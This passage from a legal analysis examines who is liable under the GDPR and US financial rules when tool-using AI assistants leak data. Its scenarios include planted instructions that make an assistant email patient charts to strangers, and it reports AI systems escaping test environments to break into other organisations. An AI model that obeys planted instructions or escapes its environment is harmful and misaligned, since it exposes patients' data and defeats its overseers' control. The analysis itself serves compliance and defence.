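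On 12 February 2026 the Dutch regulator warned of major security risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw, one of the five assistants that Lin and colleagues tested for oversharing. The Dutch government has since cited that warning and added that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does. It also noted that hijacked accounts and leaks become more likely when an autonomous assistant has broad access to apps and other sources of information. Neither the regulator nor the government assigned a role to tool operators, but a hospital that ignored such a warning would find it harder to show that its security was adequate.

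### When nobody chose the tool in advance

Suppose a nurse in the Madrid hospital asks the assistant to translate a discharge letter for a patient who reads only Romanian. The builder has connected the assistant to a marketplace with thousands of tools. The assistant finds a translation service there, sends it the letter and returns a good translation. Nobody at the hospital or the builder has heard of the service.

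An assistant cannot authorise a sub-processor because it is not a legal person, so the call was authorised only if the hospital's documents already covered it. The AEPD attributes an assistant's access to data to its design, its configuration and its users' prompts, and notes that the controller takes part in the design at least by choosing the product. The hospital therefore contributed to the call, but this does not show that it chose the recipient.

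An approved list of tools may be enough under Article 28(2), which requires authorisation for engaging another processor and expressly allows that authorisation to be general. If the builder has contracts with five translation services and the hospital has approved all five, the builder has engaged them before the assistant starts work. Choosing one of the five for a particular letter is then a practical detail, rather like choosing which data centre handles a request.

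Instructions can also be general, since no controller approves every operation. Under the 2021 guidelines, a processor can propose terms that become the controller's instructions once the controller accepts them. The contract could allow the assistant to send discharge letters, and nothing else, to any of the five services for translation. A log of each call would then show whether the assistant had kept to those terms.

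The AEPD's advice supports this argument. It recommends a catalogue of approved services and their versions, which the software can enforce as a list of permitted tools, with narrower limits for each kind of task. The agency would be unlikely to recommend such a list if it thought an assistant could never lawfully choose from one.

Approving only "translation tools" may not be enough. The hospital must decide who receives its patients' data, and approving a category leaves the choice of company to the software. The EDPB also expects a description of the processing entrusted to each sub-processor, with a clear division of responsibilities if there are several. That is difficult to write in advance when the assistant decides what to send and where.

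Under a general authorisation, the hospital must have a real opportunity to object to a new sub-processor. It has none if the assistant finds a service and uses it within seconds. The builder also needs a contract with the sub-processor that passes on the duties it owes the hospital. The AEPD warns that an assistant might accept terms or enter into a contract by mistake or because of an attack. Even if such an acceptance were valid, a translation service's standard terms would be unlikely to contain those duties.

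These arguments seem to be right about different products. If the list names companies, each has a contract, and the software refuses every other destination, letting the assistant choose among them should satisfy Article 28. The hospital would still need to limit what each tool may receive, because authorising a company does not make every disclosure to it necessary. In the AEPD's example of checking whether one employee is on an event's guest list, asking the organiser reveals less than downloading the whole list.

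An open marketplace fails the test, and better drafting would not change that, because the hospital cannot approve a company that nobody has identified. The Romanian translation was therefore probably unlawful, even if the service deleted the letter immediately and the patient was glad to have the translation.

An approved tool that calls other tools falls between these two cases. The translation service may use its own assistant, which passes difficult sentences to another company. The EDPB's requirements apply to the whole chain, so that company also needs authorisation, and the hospital must be given its name. If any company in the chain lets software pick its suppliers freely, no one above it can give the hospital a complete list.

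An approved tool can also change while its name stays the same, as postmark-mcp did when an update began copying emails. A list that records only tool names would not have caught that change. The AEPD advises controllers to decide when updates go into use and to be able to return to an earlier version.

Patients can test a hospital's records by asking who received their data. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that people who ask this are generally entitled to the recipients' actual identities. A controller may instead give just the categories of recipients if identifying them is impossible, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A hospital without a log of tool calls might argue that identifying them is impossible, but the EDPB says a controller should in principle always be able to retrieve the names.

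### Who broke the rules

The builder is the company most exposed to liability in the Romanian case. It let the assistant send a patient's letter to a sub-processor without the hospital's authorisation and without a contract binding the sub-processor to the builder's own data protection duties. It would struggle to blame the nurse, who asked for a translation but did not choose the translation service.

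The hospital is also at risk of liability, because it bought a product without being able to list who would receive the data. Checking the builder carefully would help, but the EDPB notes that a controller that has checked its processors properly may still be responsible for processing that breaks other parts of the GDPR, such as the security rules. The AEPD suggests that hospitals look beyond formal documents, for instance by testing the product and studying incidents other customers have reported.

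The translation service may have broken the GDPR without knowing it. If it was a processor, it needed a contract with the controller, and under the 2021 guidelines both are responsible when there is none. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's 30-day defence, although a regulator can take the service's ignorance into account.

It is less clear whether the builder also became a controller under Article 28(10). One can argue that it did, because by connecting the assistant to the marketplace it took over the hospital's decision about who receives patients' data. But Article 28(10) refers to determining both purposes and means, and the purpose, giving a patient a readable letter, was still the hospital's. The builder probably remained a processor and broke its duties as one. If it had kept the letters to improve its assistant, both Article 28(10) and the Spanish act would make it a controller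 for that use, because the purpose would have been its own.

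## GDPR fines and compensation after a leak

When a planted instruction makes the Madrid hospital's assistant email a patient's chart to a stranger, the Spanish regulator may fine the companies involved and the patient may demand compensation from them. Both require a violation of the GDPR, and the leak alone is not enough to establish one. After an attack, the dispute is usually about whether the data were secure enough.

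### Whether security was good enough

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk", such as encryption and regular testing. The appropriate level depends on the state of the art, the cost, the kind of data and the harm a leak could do. The hospital, the assistant builder and the model vendor each owe this duty for the same patient charts.

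In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how to judge whether security was adequate. Hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's systems, and the data of more than six million people had appeared online. The CJEU held that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to reduce risks, not eliminate them. A national court must first identify the risks that the processing creates, with their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the actual measures suited those risks.

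The first stage is likely to go against the hospital and the builder when the leak comes from a planted instruction. Their assistant reads email from strangers, can open 4,000 charts and can send messages, and the danger became public with EchoLeak in 2025. The second stage is more open, since no known filter catches every planted instruction. But some cheap measures work without recognising the instruction. The builder could restrict outgoing email to approved addresses, and the hospital could limit each nurse to the charts of current patients. A court would probably hold it against them if they had done neither. A hospital would have a much better defence if the leak came from a flaw like ReLeak, where the documentation described a block that failed.

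In a compensation claim, the hospital must prove that its security was appropriate. The CJEU has held that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient to prove this. A court may not need one if an independent authority has recently reviewed the hospital's security, but that review will soon be out of date if the assistant gains new tools with each update. Without a log of tool calls, the hospital would have little evidence to give the court.

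The ruling on proof refers only to controllers and rests partly on an accountability principle that binds only controllers. A builder might not carry the same burden of proof, so patients may find the hospital easier to sue.

### How large a fine can be

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. For breaches of Articles 28 and 32, among others, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of a business's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights over their data, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. Adequate security is one of the basic principles, under Article 5(1)(f), so a controller with weak security can face the higher maximum, while a processor normally faces the lower one.

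The lower ceiling for GDPR fines is €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters most to small companies. A builder with a turnover of €20 million faces a ceiling of €10 million, although 2% of its turnover is only €400,000. For a model vendor with a turnover of €30 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million. A technology group would gain little by selling hospital assistants through a small subsidiary, because the CJEU ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), case C-807/21, that the turnover of the whole group counts (SCL, *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR*, 2023). The case concerned a fine of over €14 million on a German property company.

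Regulators set fines within the ceilings based on the number of people affected, the sensitivity of the data, and the company's negligence, efforts to limit the harm and cooperation. Each country can decide whether to fine its public bodies. Spain does not fine most of them, so a public hospital in Madrid would probably receive a formal finding against it, while its private supplier could receive a fine for the same leak.

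In *Deutsche Wohnen* and *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (case C-683/21), both decided on the same day in 2023, the CJEU held that a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. A controller is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it knew the law. It can be at fault even if senior management did not know of the breach. A hospital can therefore be fined even if its IT staff switched on web search without telling the board.

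If a planted instruction made the assistant send out the chart, nobody at the hospital or the builder intended the leak, so to fine either one the regulator would have to show it was negligent in leaving the route open. That should be hard if the attack used a flaw nobody had seen before, and fairly easy if security researchers had described the same trick a year earlier.

### Fining the hospital for the builder's mistake

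The Lithuanian case also decided when a controller can be fined for its processor's conduct. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Lithuania's public health centre chose a company to create an app for monitoring people exposed to the virus. The centre's staff emailed the company about the questions the app should ask, and the privacy policy named both as controllers. The centre never bought the app and later asked the company to remove the centre's name, but 3,802 people had used the app.

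The CJEU held that the centre could be a controller even though it had processed no data itself and had not expressly agreed to the app's release. The centre could have avoided that status by expressly objecting before the release. Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, calls this the court's first ruling on legal responsibility for AI tools, but notes that the judgment never uses the term. The app collected names and addresses, so calling it an AI tool is generous. Still, a hospital that helps to specify an assistant and then stays silent when the builder adds a tool would have trouble denying that it took part in the decision.

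On fines, the CJEU ruled that a regulator can fine a controller for unlawful processing that a processor carried out on its behalf. This does not apply if the processor

- used the data for its own purposes,
- handled them in a way incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set, or
- acted in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

In these situations the processor itself counts as a controller.

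When a planted instruction causes the leak, the builder gains nothing from it, so the hospital could not argue that the builder acted for its own purposes. The hospital would instead argue that it never consented to sending charts to strangers. The better reading is probably that the nurse's request to summarise the inbox was exactly the work the hospital had arranged, and that the builder did it insecurely. If every security failure fell outside the controller's arrangements, controllers would hardly ever answer for their processors. It would also be strange to treat a builder as a controller because somebody tricked its software. But the wording leaves room for the hospital's argument, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

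The case of the assistant that picked a Romanian translation service from an open marketplace is different. If the hospital's contract listed five approved services and barred all others, using a sixth looks incompatible with the hospital's arrangements, and the fine should fall on the builder. The court's wording seems wider than the EDPB's test, which depends on who decided the purposes and means, so the builder might be a controller. If the contract didn't specify which services the assistant could use, the hospital's position would be far weaker.

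Giving a supplier detailed instructions can protect a European hospital from a fine for the supplier's conduct. Under HIPAA, however, having the right to give such instructions can expose an American hospital to a penalty for that conduct. Both hospitals are still accountable for their own weak security.

### Fines on suppliers and their customers

No published European fine seems to concern an assistant's tool call, but this is limited evidence because regulators do not publish every decision. In France, 67 of the 83 sanctions that the data protection regulator, the CNIL, imposed in 2025 went through a simplified procedure whose decisions it never publishes, according to Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL's deliberations in 2025* (2026). Still, several published fines were for failures that an assistant could easily repeat.

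| Date | Company | Fined as | Fine | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Dedalus Biologie, France | Processor | €1.5 million | Took more data than its clients asked for; unprotected server; inadequate contracts |
| March 2025 | Advanced, UK | Processor | £3.07 million | Customer account without multi-factor login |
| June 2025 | Vodafone, Germany | Controller | €15 million | Did not properly vet and monitor partner agencies |
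| October 2025 | Capita plc, UK | Controller | £8 million | Weak internal barriers; slow response to an alert |
| October 2025 | Capita Pension Solutions, UK | Processor | £6 million | The same attack and security failings |
| December 2025 | Mobius Solutions, outside the EU | Processor | €1 million | Kept a former client's data and used them for its own services |
| December 2025 | Nexpublica, France | Software supplier | €1.7 million | Left known flaws unfixed |
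| September 2026 | Hôpital Privé de la Loire, France | Controller | €500,000 | Weak login; access too broad; no detection of unusual activity |

The Dedalus case is the nearest precedent for an assistant that passes on more data than its task needs. Dedalus worked for medical laboratories, and data on about 500,000 patients leaked (Cooley, *Breach of patients' data leads to heavy sanctions in France*). When the laboratories moved to other software, Dedalus exceeded their instructions by using a tool that could only extract whole patient files. It argued that the laboratories had approved the work through after-sales tickets, but the CNIL found that the tickets only summarized the support team's work and did not amount to approval (Orrick, *French Data Protection Authority Fines Processor*, 2022). A builder that treats nurses' chat requests as the hospital's instructions could face the same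 objection.

Orrick also reports that Dedalus had revenue of €18.8 million and net profit of about €2.2 million in 2019. The fine was roughly 8% of revenue and two thirds of profit. A cap of 2% of revenue would have limited the fine to €376,000, but the €10 million ceiling allowed the larger sum. The security failings were basic. *Administrative fine in the amount of 1.5 million euros*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), mentions a server with no encryption, a public area that anyone on the internet could open without logging in, and no procedure for handling alerts.

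The British fines followed attacks on large suppliers. In August 2022, hackers used a customer account to break into Advanced, which provided software to the National Health Service, putting the data of 79,404 people at risk (ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025)). Advanced was the first processor the ICO fined, and the regulator reduced the fine from the proposed amount of about £6 million to £3.07 million, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider*.

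Capita ran pension schemes for hundreds of organisations. In March 2023, its security team received an alert within ten minutes of the first intrusion, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target of one hour. Testers had reported weaknesses in its network at least three times, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). An unusual tool call by an AI assistant is a similar warning, and it helps little unless someone acts on it. The ICO cut the combined fine from a provisional £45 million to £14 million after Capita pointed to its improvements and its support for those affected. Capita then admitted liability and agreed not to appeal.

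Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements* (2025) reports that the breach affected about 6.0 million people whose data Capita processed for other organisations and 632,000 for whom it was the controller. Yet Capita plc, fined as a controller, paid more than its pensions subsidiary, fined as a processor. One likely reason is that the ICO found that Capita plc had broken both Article 5(1)(f) and Article 32, while the subsidiary had broken only Article 32.

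Blaming employees may not protect a supplier from a fine. In December 2025 the CNIL fined Mobius, which had run advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer and kept a copy of more than 46 million users' data after the contract ended. Mobius told the regulator that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge. According to CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), the company was still responsible for what they did, and no clause in the contract let it use the data to improve its own services. Mobius was fined even though it had no establishment in the EU. An American company that used European patients' charts to improve its assistant would be in much the same position.

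Nexpublica's software served people with disabilities, and some users could open documents about other people. According to CNIL's *Data security* (2025), audits had already identified most of the flaws, but the company corrected them only after the leaks. For an assistant builder, a penetration test that finds a planted-instruction flaw would be useful only if someone then fixes the flaw; otherwise, the report becomes evidence of negligence.

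The Loire hospital breach most closely resembles the hospital case. In summer 2025 an attacker used a single account to reach the records of 524,867 patients, because the hospital had not limited each professional to the patients in their care. The attacker extracted data for several days without setting off an alarm. In *Health data breach* (2026), CNIL faults the hospital for both failings, and for informing the patients but not the 202,246 people they had named as trusted contacts. An assistant that can open any chart for any nurse recreates the first failing, and an attacker who exploited it with a planted instruction would not need a stolen password.

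Vodafone is the clearest example of a controller fined over its suppliers. Partner agencies sold contracts on its behalf, and some of their employees invented contracts or altered customers' existing ones. Germany's federal regulator fined Vodafone €15 million for inadequate checks on the agencies and another €30 million for weak login procedures. A hospital that accepted a builder's assurances and never tested the product could likewise be fined for inadequate checks on its supplier.

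### What a patient can claim

Fines go to the state. Article 82 of the GDPR gives patients a right to compensation for financial and other harm. A patient has to show a breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between them, but the damage need not meet any minimum level of seriousness.

In the Bulgarian case, a woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals would misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. The CJEU held that fear of misuse can itself be damage, provided the national court finds the fear well founded. It also noted that the GDPR's preamble lists mere loss of control over one's data as a harm a breach can cause.

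A patient whose chart went to an attacker would usually meet this test easily. The claim would be weaker if the assistant only put a name and a diagnosis into a web search, because a search company is unlikely to misuse them. In a 2024 case about a shop that briefly gave a customer's papers to the wrong person, the CJEU ruled that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough. The patient might still argue loss of control, so a European patient has at least an arguable claim even without financial loss.

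The hospital cannot avoid paying merely because a criminal planted the instruction. It must prove that it was not "in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, for instance by showing that its own breach did not cause it. Its failure to encrypt a backup, for example, would be irrelevant if the chart had left by email. Processors are liable only if they broke a GDPR duty placed on processors or went outside the controller's lawful instructions. Article 32 is one of those duties, so a builder with poor security is liable too.

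Under Article 82(4), every company responsible for damage from the same processing is liable to the patient for all of it. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares from them. Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant send out one patient's chart, and a Spanish court puts the damage at €600. The court finds the hospital 30% responsible because it gave the assistant every chart, the builder 60% because it let the assistant email any address, and the model vendor 10% because it failed to switch on a protection it had promised. If the patient sues only the hospital, the hospital pays the full €600 and can then recover €360 from the builder and €60 from the vendor, which leaves it bearing €180.

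| Company | All three can pay | Builder is insolvent | Vendor was not responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | €180 | €540 | €200 |
| Assistant builder | €360 | €0 | €400 |
| Model vendor | €60 | €60 | €0 |

If the builder is insolvent, the hospital can still recover only the vendor's €60 share. In the last column, the court finds that the vendor kept its promise and divides the whole sum between the hospital and the builder in the same proportion as before. The shares are invented, and the GDPR has no formula for them.

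The patient's choice of defendant can decide who bears the loss. If the patient had sued the vendor while the builder was insolvent, the vendor would have paid €600, recovered €180 from the hospital and lost the remaining €420, despite having only a tenth of the fault. A rich model vendor is therefore worth suing even if its part was small, though the patient would first have to identify the company and prove that it had some responsibility.

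Small awards to individual patients can add up to a large sum. If all 4,000 charts leaked and every patient won €600, the total would be €2.4 million. If the builder were insolvent, the hospital would bear €2.16 million of that, more than four times the Loire hospital's fine.

### The Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission's planned action against OpenAI and Anthropic falls under the EU's AI Act rather than the GDPR. In the summer of 2026, AI systems at both companies got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirms only that it has asked both companies for information and is assessing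 their replies.

The Act's penalties can reach 3% of a company's annual sales, but its research exemption may cover these incidents because they happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. The Commission's sources suggest that the companies may still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

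A fine under the AI Act would punish a developer for how it managed its own models. It would not establish whether a hospital or an assistant builder had protected patients' charts, or compensate anyone. If the escaped systems copied personal data, national data protection regulators could investigate that separately under the GDPR.

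## United States rules for banks, brokers and other financial firms that rely on vendors

The GDPR applies to both hospitals and banks, but in the United States a financial firm's duties depend on what kind of firm it is and who licenses it. A national bank, a mortgage broker and a stockbroker that lost the same records through the same assistant could answer to different regulators. Their rules share the principle that a firm may delegate work to a vendor but keeps the legal duty that goes with it.

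Much of this law goes back to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, in which Congress told financial regulators to set standards for protecting customers' information.

| Rule or document | Firms it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on third-party relationships (2023) | Banks | Guidance |
| Interagency information security guidelines | Banks | Binding, despite the name |
| Safeguards Rule | Mortgage brokers, finance companies, tax preparers and other non-banks | Binding |
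| Regulation S-P | Brokers, investment advisers, funds and transfer agents | Binding |
| Part 500 | Firms licensed by New York's financial regulator | Binding |
| New York's letter on vendors (October 2025) | The same firms | Guidance |
| FINRA's yearly oversight reports | Brokers | Guidance on binding rules |

### What the banking agencies expect

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervise American banks, wrote in their June 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* that using a vendor "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance covers any business arrangement with another company, even one without a contract or payment. A search engine that the bank's assistant calls could therefore count as a third party, even if nobody at the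 bank has ever dealt with it.

The agencies divide a vendor relationship into five stages, which apply to the assistant in the bank case roughly as follows:

1. *Planning.* The bank considers what customer information the vendor will reach and how much work it will pass to subcontractors. It might ask here whether the assistant needs a whole account history to explain one charge.
2. *Due diligence.* The bank examines the vendor's security, including the results of penetration tests, and how the vendor picks and oversees its own suppliers. If a vendor won't share something, the bank should record the gap and then add controls, find the information elsewhere or consider another vendor.
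3. *Contract.* The bank negotiates rights to audit, notice of breaches, and limits on what the vendor and its subcontractors may do with customer data. It may also require the vendor to get consent before subcontracting. For an assistant, the contract would need to treat a new tool as a new subcontractor, or the clause will miss most of the problem.
4. *Monitoring.* The bank watches for changes in the vendor's controls and subcontractors, more often where the risk is higher.
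5. *Exit.* The bank gets its data back or has the vendor destroy them, and closes the connections between the two companies' systems. With a connector, that includes cancelling the stored tokens.

The agencies also describe it as good practice to keep a current inventory of all third parties, including subcontractors where the risk justifies it. A bank that kept such an inventory properly would have found most hidden tool paths while compiling it.

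An examiner cannot penalise a bank merely for departing from the 2023 guidance. But the agencies can enforce the interagency information security guidelines, which they issued under the 1999 Act. These guidelines require a bank to choose its service providers carefully, to oblige them by contract to protect customer information and, where its risk assessment calls for it, to monitor them. The 2023 guidance is best read as a detailed account of how the agencies think a bank can meet duties like these.

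On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed replacing that guidance with a shorter version, which Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) summarises. Banks would remain liable for what vendors do in performing regulated banking activities. But the proposal leaves out the lists of points to cover in contracts and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Under the proposal, an inventory of vendor relationships "may be useful", and a bank could leave out those that pose limited risk, such as clerical ones. The comment period was due to end on 16 November, but the agencies extended it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

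The proposal's definition of a "higher-risk" relationship fits data leaks badly. A relationship would qualify if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or, with material likelihood, material harm to the bank's finances. That test suits a payment processor that might go offline, but a connector that copies account histories to a stranger has not been disrupted and may seem to the bank to be working perfectly. An examiner could read "disrupted" broadly enough to include a security failure, and probably would after a large leak. A bank sorting its vendors before any leak might not, and could put the connector in the low-risk group that it need not list.

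### Non-bank lenders, brokers and firms with a New York licence

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial firms, such as mortgage brokers, that no banking agency or securities regulator supervises. These firms must take reasonable steps to select capable service providers, bind them by contract to maintain safeguards, and reassess them periodically. The rule also requires internal controls directly relevant to an AI assistant: limits on who can access customer information, an inventory of data and systems, procedures for managing changes, and logs of what authorised users do. Firms holding information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the paperwork but not from the vendor duties.

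The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended Regulation S-P in 2024, and larger firms had to comply by December 2025. Mondaq's *New SEC Cybersecurity Rules Begin to Take Effect* reports that trade associations asked for more time but the SEC refused, so the deadline for smaller firms stayed at 3 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *"Smaller Entities" Must Comply with Amended Regulation S-P by June 3, 2026* (2026), each firm needs an incident response programme, procedures for notifying customers, and oversight of its service providers. The SEC dropped its proposal to require a written contract with every service provider. Firms must instead oversee providers through due diligence and monitoring, and keep proof that they did. Baker Donelson's *Regulation S-P June 3, 2026 Compliance Deadline for Smaller Investment Advisers* lists the required records, including provider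 agreements or other evidence of oversight, and a note of each unauthorised access the firm detects. An adviser whose AI assistant doesn't log its tool calls may have no information to record about unauthorised access through them.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, holds that existing rules apply whatever the technology, including the rule that brokers must supervise their business. In its January 2025 oversight report, it suggested that contracts should stop vendors from feeding customer information into open generative AI tools. In the next edition, published that December, it warned that AI agents may go beyond what the user intended or authorised and may mishandle sensitive data. It suggested that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach and record its actions. Neither report creates a duty, but a broker that ignored them would find it harder to defend its supervision.

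Part 500, a regulation from New York's Department of Financial Services, is one of the more demanding binding rules. It applies to banks, insurers, mortgage companies and others that hold a licence from the department, so a nationally chartered bank may fall outside it. Each firm must have a written policy on third-party service providers that covers risk assessment, minimum security practices, due diligence and periodic review. Every April, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a statement of whether the firm materially complied with the rule during the previous year.

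The department's letter of October 2025 explains Part 500 and adds no new requirements. It reminds firms that they cannot delegate responsibility for compliance to a vendor. It also recommends contract terms on subcontractors and on whether a vendor may train AI models with the firm's data, and tells firms to include software integrations when they revoke a departing vendor's access.

### When a regulator can reach the vendor itself

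Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) describes the regulators' traditional approach as holding the bank responsible for its vendors. Since 1962, the Bank Service Company Act has also let a bank's regulator examine certain services that others perform for the bank, "by contract or otherwise", as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. These services include bookkeeping, accounting and "similar functions", which the agencies have long taken to include data processing. The bank must also notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

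In the bank case, the Act clearly covers the company that hosts the customer database. It very probably covers the assistant builder too, since the bank's own staff would otherwise answer questions about charges. The agencies say in their 2023 guidance that they may take enforcement action over violations by a bank "or its third party", but examining a vendor is much easier than penalising it, and penalties normally fall on the bank.

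The model vendor is two steps away from the bank, because its contract is with the builder. The Act arguably still covers the vendor, because it applies to the work regardless of who signed the contract, and the model produces the answers that the bank's customers receive. But the vendor sells a general service to the builder and may not know that a bank is involved. The Act's wording seems to favor coverage, though no court appears to have settled the question. In practice, the agencies have few examiners and concentrate on the large vendors that many banks depend on, which may now include a handful of model vendors.

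The binding security rules are narrower. The Safeguards Rule, Regulation S-P and the interagency security guidelines all define a service provider as a company with access to customer information through services it provides *directly* to the financial firm. That definition covers the assistant's builder but not its model vendor, even though the vendor receives the account history with every request. The firm is supposed to manage the vendor indirectly, by requiring the builder to control its suppliers. If a bank builds its own assistant on a rented model, the model vendor is a service provider because the bank buys from it directly.

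The FTC can also act against a vendor directly. It has no power over banks, but its authority over unfair or deceptive practices covers most companies that sell to them. A model vendor that promised to delete requests but kept them could face FTC action even if it had no direct contract with the bank. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it settles for an order that governs the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and fines the company if it breaks the order.

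The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also has authority over companies that provide a material service to consumer finance firms. Its statute excludes support services "of a type provided to businesses generally", and a model vendor would surely claim that exclusion.

Regulators have shown some interest in dealing with vendors more directly. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) asked how small banks' difficulties with essential suppliers affect their ability to compete, and what the agency could do about them. The FDIC is pursuing an independent body that would help certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) gives its likely name as the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization. Certification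 could spare a small bank from investigating a large vendor alone, but it would offer little assurance about a connector that changed a week later.

### One altered connector in the bank case

Suppose an intruder breaks into the company that hosts the bank's customer database and adds a few lines of code to the next connector update. For six weeks, the assistant answers customers correctly, but every account history it reads also goes to an outside server.

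The bank is accountable first, under the binding interagency security guidelines. An examiner would ask how the bank chose the hosting company, what the contract required, and whether anyone monitored the connector after approving it. If the connector runs on the bank's own systems, the bank's network logs should show traffic to an unfamiliar address, and six weeks is a long time to miss it. If it runs on the hosting company's servers, the bank could not have seen the copying, and would have to show that it had required notice of changes and reviewed independent tests.

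The hosting company is the bank's direct service provider. The bank's regulator can examine it, and the FTC could pursue it over its security. The builder is also a service provider, but the bank chose the database company, and the builder's software only sent requests to a connector the bank had approved. The builder would be in a worse position if it had installed the update automatically. The model vendor received the same histories and did nothing wrong with them, so regulators have no reason to pursue it over the leak.

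The rules that apply depend on the type of firm that deploys the assistant. A mortgage company would answer to the FTC under the Safeguards Rule, and might be found to lack a procedure for managing changes. A brokerage would answer to the SEC under Regulation S-P, and the SEC would want its records of vendor oversight. A bank chartered by New York would also have to answer to the state under Part 500. If its executives had signed the April compliance statement without knowing what the connector was, signing it could be a second violation.

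Under these rules, each regulator decides whether a company met its own duty. The rules don't divide blame between the bank and the hosting company by percentage, as a Spanish court could between defendants under the GDPR, so the companies settle that split between themselves.

### Generative AI and the model-risk guidance

Since 2011, banks have followed guidance on "model risk", the danger of relying on a flawed calculation, for instance in credit scoring. When the agencies revised the guidance on 17 April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI, including language models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also announced that they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI.

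The omission does not exempt an assistant from supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general risk-management expectations still apply to these tools, and examiners seem to have acted accordingly. Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were using their existing powers over vendors, models and consumer protection to examine AI. They paid particular attention to whether AI tools were using information the tools were not authorized to access, and banks had to show how they would leave a vendor whose system was compromised. By October regulators were stepping up their efforts, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

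The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following a presidential order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge an assistant more by the consequences of failure than by its sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

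Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how the framework covers an assistant's tools. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document which data and systems the assistant can access and what it is allowed to do. Examiners may treat the breadth of its permissions and tool access as part of the "attack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could get in. The framework uses "may" throughout and creates no new expectations for banks, so its effect will come from the questions examiners ask.

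Those examiners have also lost some of their leverage. On 27 August the OCC and the FDIC finalized a rule that raises the bar for formal supervisory criticism and defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" (PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions*, 2026). Examiners may now find it harder to make a bank fix an undocumented tool connection that has not leaked anything. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the regulators to scrap such policies because of AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have also complained to Congress, and contrasts this with a year in which federal agencies kept agentic AI out of their guidance.

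### What regulators have penalised

No published American penalty against a financial firm seems to concern an AI assistant's tool call. The closest cases involve vendors, cloud computing and changes to ordinary software.

| Date | Company | Regulator | Sum | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Capital One | OCC | $80 million | Poor risk assessment before moving systems to the cloud |
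| October 2020 | Morgan Stanley | OCC | $60 million | Poor oversight of vendors that disposed of old equipment; no proper inventory of the data on it |
| December 2020 | Ascension Data & Analytics | FTC | No fine | Did not vet a vendor that left mortgage records exposed |
| September 2022 | Morgan Stanley Smith Barney | SEC | $35 million | Hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data |
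| January 2025 | PayPal | New York | $2 million | Untrained staff changed how customers' tax forms reached them |
| August 2025 | Healthplex, a dental benefits company | New York | $2 million | No multi-factor login for email; no limit on how long it kept messages |
| October 2025 | Eight car insurers | New York | More than $14 million | Online quote tools exposed driving licence numbers |

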